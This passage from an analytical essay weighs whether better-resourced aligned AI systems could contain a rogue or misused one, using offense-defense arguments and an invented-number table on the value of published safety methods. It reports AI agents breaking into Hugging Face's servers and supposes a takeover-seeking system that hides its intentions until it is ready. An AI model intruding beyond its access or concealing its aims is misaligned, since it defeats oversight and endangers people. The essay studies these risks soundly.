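If the group's own precautions fail, safety depends on everyone else. Alexander thinks they may be able to stop an attempted takeover by an open-weight system. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the closed systems were aligned and an open-weight one was not, the closed systems would have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a response. He expects defenders to have the advantage even after that.

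A related argument is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, if people can align AI, the aligned systems can fight for control as hard as the rogue ones, so the side with more resources should win. An uncontrolled group would usually have far fewer resources than the large companies. But the essay questions whether people should hand their defence to systems that act at superhuman speed, since people could lose control that way too. Even if the aligned side won, the conflict could do enormous damage.

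Both arguments assume that the better-resourced systems are aligned, and Alexander admits that nobody yet knows how to align them. OpenAI had a large lead over any uncontrolled group when its own agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

The other weakness is that attack may be easier than defence. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* gives the usual reason, that defenders have to protect many weak points while an attacker needs to find only one. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* notes that states tend to copy each other's offensive technologies, which limits how long an attacker keeps an advantage. But copying may not save people from an AI system, because people have biological weaknesses that the system doesn't share. The essay's crude example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable, so that people would need sealed buildings to survive but the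 AI wouldn't.

Bostrom gives a similar example in which a destructive microorganism is cheap to engineer but too expensive to protect against. Each additional independent group that has the technology makes it more likely that one of them will release the organism, perhaps by accident. He also warns that AI systems built from the same open code may share a control flaw, so the defenders' systems could fail in the same way as the attacker's.

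The balance probably differs by threat. A lead of several months helps a lot in cybersecurity, but much less in biology, where a defence may take years. *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* says that people who work on biosecurity often think attackers have the advantage, but it also argues that the idea of such a balance rests on a widespread misunderstanding.

On misuse, Alexander's argument relies more on politics than on technology. He expects a limited attack to come first and frighten governments into acting, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. He adds that most bioterrorists are bad at it, since the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. However, the median gives very little information about the worst attack, which is the one that matters here.

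Alexander acknowledges that the warning might never come, because bioterrorism is rare and AI is progressing quickly. If effectiveness doubled every four months, it would take about three years to rise from twice to a thousand times today's level. If serious attempts averaged one every three years, there would be a 37 per cent chance of none in that time. He thinks it more likely that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alarm people first.

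He does not expect a similar warning from a superintelligent system that wanted to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. Waiting for a small disaster therefore makes some sense for crime, but none for the kind of accident an uncontrolled group might cause with a very capable system.

### A group that trails and a group that gets there first

If an uncontrolled group is months behind the leaders, other developers have already had systems of similar ability. They may have found faults in those systems, published some remedies and prepared defences. The group's own safety methods matter, but they are not the only protection.

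If the group builds a dangerous system before anyone else does, nobody else will have a comparable system to contain it. Published research is then almost the only outside help the group has, but nobody has tested that research on a system so capable. The table compares the two cases using invented numbers.

| | Group months behind | Group that gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control without published methods | 50% | 50% |
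| Chance that others contain the system | 80% | 10% |
| Share of these failures that published methods prevent | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe without the methods | 10% | 45% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the methods | 5% | 36% |

Published research lowers the risk more when it is used by the group that builds a dangerous system first, by nine percentage points instead of five, even though the methods work less than half as well there. With these numbers, the methods make a bigger difference in the first group if they prevent more than about 11 per cent of its failures.

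The answer changes if Alexander is wrong about containment. If others could contain the trailing group's system only 30 per cent of the time, the methods would lower the risk in that case by 17.5 points, more than they would for the group that gets there first. As attack becomes easier relative to defence, it matters more that even trailing groups use good methods.

A trailing group is also much more likely than the other case, because frontier models are expensive. With the numbers in the table, the research would prevent more catastrophes overall among trailing groups than in the other case if trailing groups were more than about twice as likely.

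The two cases also call for different publication policies. Leaders can give a trailing group remedies they have already tested and withhold the details that would help it catch up. A group that builds a dangerous system first can use only what researchers have published by then, and if it works in secret, nobody will know to send it more.
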